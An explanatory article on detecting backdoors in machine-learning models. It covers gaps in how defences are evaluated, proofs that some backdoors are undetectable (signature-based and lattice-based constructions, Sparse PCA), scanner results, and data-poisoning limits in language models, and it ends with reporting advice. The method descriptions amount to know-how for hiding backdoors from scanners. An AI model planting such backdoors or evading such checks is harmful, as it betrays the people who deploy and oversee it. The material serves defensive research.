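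Published evaluations often leave out information needed to judge what a clean scan shows. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from leading security and AI conferences. About 73 per cent of the defences were tested on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, and only about 20 per cent on the full ImageNet collection. Roughly 5 per cent of the papers reported running time, and most did not discuss how the defence affects a model without a backdoor.

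About 58 per cent of the papers in the review considered an attacker who adapts to the defence, which contradicts the review's introduction, where it says researchers "almost never" test against such attackers. Even when a paper considers an adaptive attacker, the test may still be easy, because the people who choose the attack usually want their defence to succeed.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that almost all defences are evaluated only on backdoored models, with no false-alarm rate. A scanner that flags every model would score perfectly in such a test. In the review's own small trial on ten backdoored models, Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN generally found successful BadNets backdoors but missed those planted with correctly labelled pictures. The review describes no clean models for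 comparison, so it also reports no false-alarm rate for this trial.

### Why no scanner can detect every backdoor

Better tests would show more clearly what a scanner can find, but detection also has theoretical limits that testing can't remove. Pichler and colleagues treat detection as a statistical decision about whether all the training data came from the clean distribution or the attacker replaced a share of it with examples from another distribution. The detector has to work against every attacker whose distribution differs enough from the clean one.

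Their main theorem gives the detector far more than a recipient would have. It sees the whole training set, knows the exact distribution of clean data and has unlimited computing power. The only thing it lacks is knowledge of what the attacker's data look like. If it is to be wrong with probability at most α, the number of training examples N must satisfy

N ≥ ½ ln 2α + √(¼(ln 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) ln(1/2α)).

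Here |X| is the number of possible examples, and β limits how much the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap, with 0 meaning no overlap. For α = 0.05, β = 0.1 and a million possible examples, N must be at least 479. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale pictures of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels, so for these N would have to exceed 10⁹⁴³. If there are infinitely many possible examples, some attacker can always reduce the detector to guessing.

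The square root comes from the same mathematics as the birthday problem. If every possible picture is equally likely in clean data, and the attacker draws from a secret tenth of them, no single picture reveals which distribution it came from. The detector can rely only on the attacker's pictures repeating sooner than clean ones would, and repeats are very rare when the number of possible pictures is huge.

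Real photographs and stickers on stop signs are nothing like this. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work in specific scenarios. For example, if the poisoned examples never occur in clean data, β is 0 and the bound does not rule out detection. The theorem, like Khaddaj and colleagues' result on natural features, means that a gradient search needs some assumption about the attacker. It also means that extra computing power cannot replace that assumption.

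### Triggers protected by cryptography

Other proofs instead limit the defender to computations that finish in a reasonable time. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor and sells applicants tiny changes to their details that guarantee approval.

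One of Goldwasser and colleagues' results applies to any classifier and assumes that secure digital signatures exist. The holder of a secret key can sign a message and anyone can check the signature, but nobody else can forge one. A backdoor can work the same way, with a model that recognises a valid trigger but doesn't contain the information needed to make one. The researchers prove that no efficient procedure can find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, even with full access to the backdoored model's weights.

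This defeats any practical gradient search for the planted trigger. The search may still return a patch, but the original model would give the same answer as the backdoored one on every picture tested with that patch. This construction does not hide the part of the network that checks signatures, so the customer might find evidence of a backdoor by inspecting the network's structure and still be unable to activate it.

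Their other main result is a way to hide the backdoor itself from a customer who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to certain networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and untrained. The company follows the prescribed training procedure, uses the prescribed data, and tampers only with the random numbers. For one type of network, telling the backdoored model from one that wasn't tampered with is as hard as solving certain lattice problems, and much of the newest cryptography relies on those problems being hard.

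The trigger in such a network is small. For inputs with d numbers, ordinary adversarial examples need a change of about √d, while the backdoor needs only about dᵋ, where ε can be a small positive number. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.25, those changes are 100 and 10, ignoring constant factors. Neural Cleanse relies on the planted trigger being unusually small, and here it would be. But no efficient search can reliably find this trigger, because such a search would also tell backdoored networks from clean ones and thereby solve the lattice problem.

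This result does not directly cover modern networks, whose layers are all trained. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. They suggest reducing the risk without having to detect the backdoor, for instance by having the company prove that it ran the training correctly and used properly generated random numbers. Adding noise to every input can also neutralise a backdoor, but only if the customer knows an upper limit on the trigger's size.

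### Sparse secrets in trained classifiers

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* extends this approach to trained image classifiers, including ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. The attacker changes only the fully connected layers at the end of the network. The defender has all the weights, can use the same kind of data and knows the general method, but does not know the trigger, the target class or the attacker's random choices.

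The proof assumes that a statistical problem called Sparse PCA is hard. The problem is to decide whether many lists of random numbers are pure noise or vary slightly more along one secret direction that involves only a few positions. Researchers believe that no efficient method can do this if the signal is faint enough. They base this belief on another unsolved problem, detecting a small group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network.

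The paper compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has random noise added to its weights. It proves that the difference between any efficient detector's detection rate and its false-alarm rate shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider. A gradient search is one such detector, so with wide enough layers it must flag the noisy clean models almost as often as the backdoored ones.

The experiments covered nine combinations of data and architecture, with ten backdoored and ten clean reference models for each. These are the average shares of models that three inversion-based scanners flagged.

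| Scanner | Backdoored models flagged | Clean reference models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 33% | 34% |
| FeatureRE | 32% | 31% |
| UNICORN | 31% | 17% |

The paper reports a mean advantage of 0.12 over all three, and 0.14 for Neural Cleanse. This mean uses the absolute difference in each combination, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling. With ten models of each kind, a scanner that flagged a third of all models at random would score about 0.17 on average. Neural Cleanse therefore did no better than guessing. UNICORN may have detected something, although its results varied greatly between combinations.

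ResNet-18 models trained on photographs of house numbers averaged 94.3 per cent accuracy in the clean reference version and 85.2 per cent with the backdoor. A defender who knew the normal accuracy could therefore also identify many of the backdoored models with a simple accuracy test. The guarantee should rule this out, because an accuracy test is an efficient detector too. The most likely explanation is that the guarantee holds only for much wider layers than these, since the proof doesn't state how fast a detector's advantage shrinks as layers widen. For the vision transformers, accuracy fell by at most 1.4 points, so an accuracy test would be much less useful.

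This gives recipients reason to be wary of models from untrusted sources, but it does not prove that scanning is pointless. The paper shows that the attack is possible on practical architectures. Its experiments do not establish that every efficient scanner would fail on networks of that size.

### Poisoned data and the limits of secrecy

An attacker who can only poison the training data is less able to keep such secrets. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, which might look for a fixed word, a writing style or something that depends on a secret key. Suppose the attacker plants the rule by training a model on 1,000 labelled examples. If the backdoor works, the model has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with 1,000 labelled examples of the same kind can use the same training procedure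 to obtain a model that recognises triggers about as well.

If an attacker can plant a rule this way, a defender can learn it from the same number of examples, so a rule that is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn cannot be planted this way. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the rule was easy, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

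The argument covers only attacks in which the secret reaches the model through the training labels, not those in which the attacker edits the weights, tampers with the random numbers or optimises the poisoned inputs around a secret key. The model's origin therefore matters when interpreting a clean scan. Some of the most worrying constructions are available to an attacker who supplies the weights, but not to one who only supplies data to a trusted party that trains the model.

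Kaneko's proof requires examples of the trigger, which the recipient of a suspect model usually doesn't have. The proof covers reconstructing the rule, not detecting the backdoor or searching for a single trigger, so gradient shaping, which also works by poisoning data, can still defeat a gradient search. Kaneko's result would help a defender most after an incident, when logs might contain enough triggered inputs to learn from.

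### What to report after a clean scan

"No backdoor found" is of little use to a reader who doesn't know what the scanner looked for. Abad and colleagues recommend in their review that researchers report repeated runs, running time, results on models without a backdoor and tests against adaptive attackers. Someone reporting on a single model should adapt this advice and state:

- which file they scanned, who trained it and who could have changed the weights since;
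- which kinds and sizes of trigger the search covered, and whether it included triggers that work on only one source class;
- the scanner's settings, the number of clean inputs and random starts, and any searches that ran out of time;
- the strongest candidate the search found, with its size and its ASR on inputs that the search had not used;
- how many backdoored and clean models of the same type the scanner judged correctly with exactly these settings;
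- whether any of those backdoored models came from someone who was trying to evade the scanner.

Detection and false-alarm rates should be reported with the number of models tested, because a small test leaves the true rates uncertain. If a scanner finds 54 of 60 backdoors, its measured detection rate is 90 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be between 80 and 95 per cent. If it raises three false alarms on 60 clean models, its measured false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be between 2 and 14 per cent.

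A short report on a traffic-sign classifier, with invented figures, might read: "We searched all 1,806 pairs of source and target classes for patches covering up to 6 per cent of the picture, with five random starts each. The best patch made the model assign the target class to 31 per cent of 500 pictures not used in the search. With the same settings, we found 54 of 60 patch backdoors in similar models and wrongly flagged 3 of 60 clean models. We did not search for colour filters or warps, or test the search on backdoors designed to evade it. The supplier trained the model, and we could not verify how."
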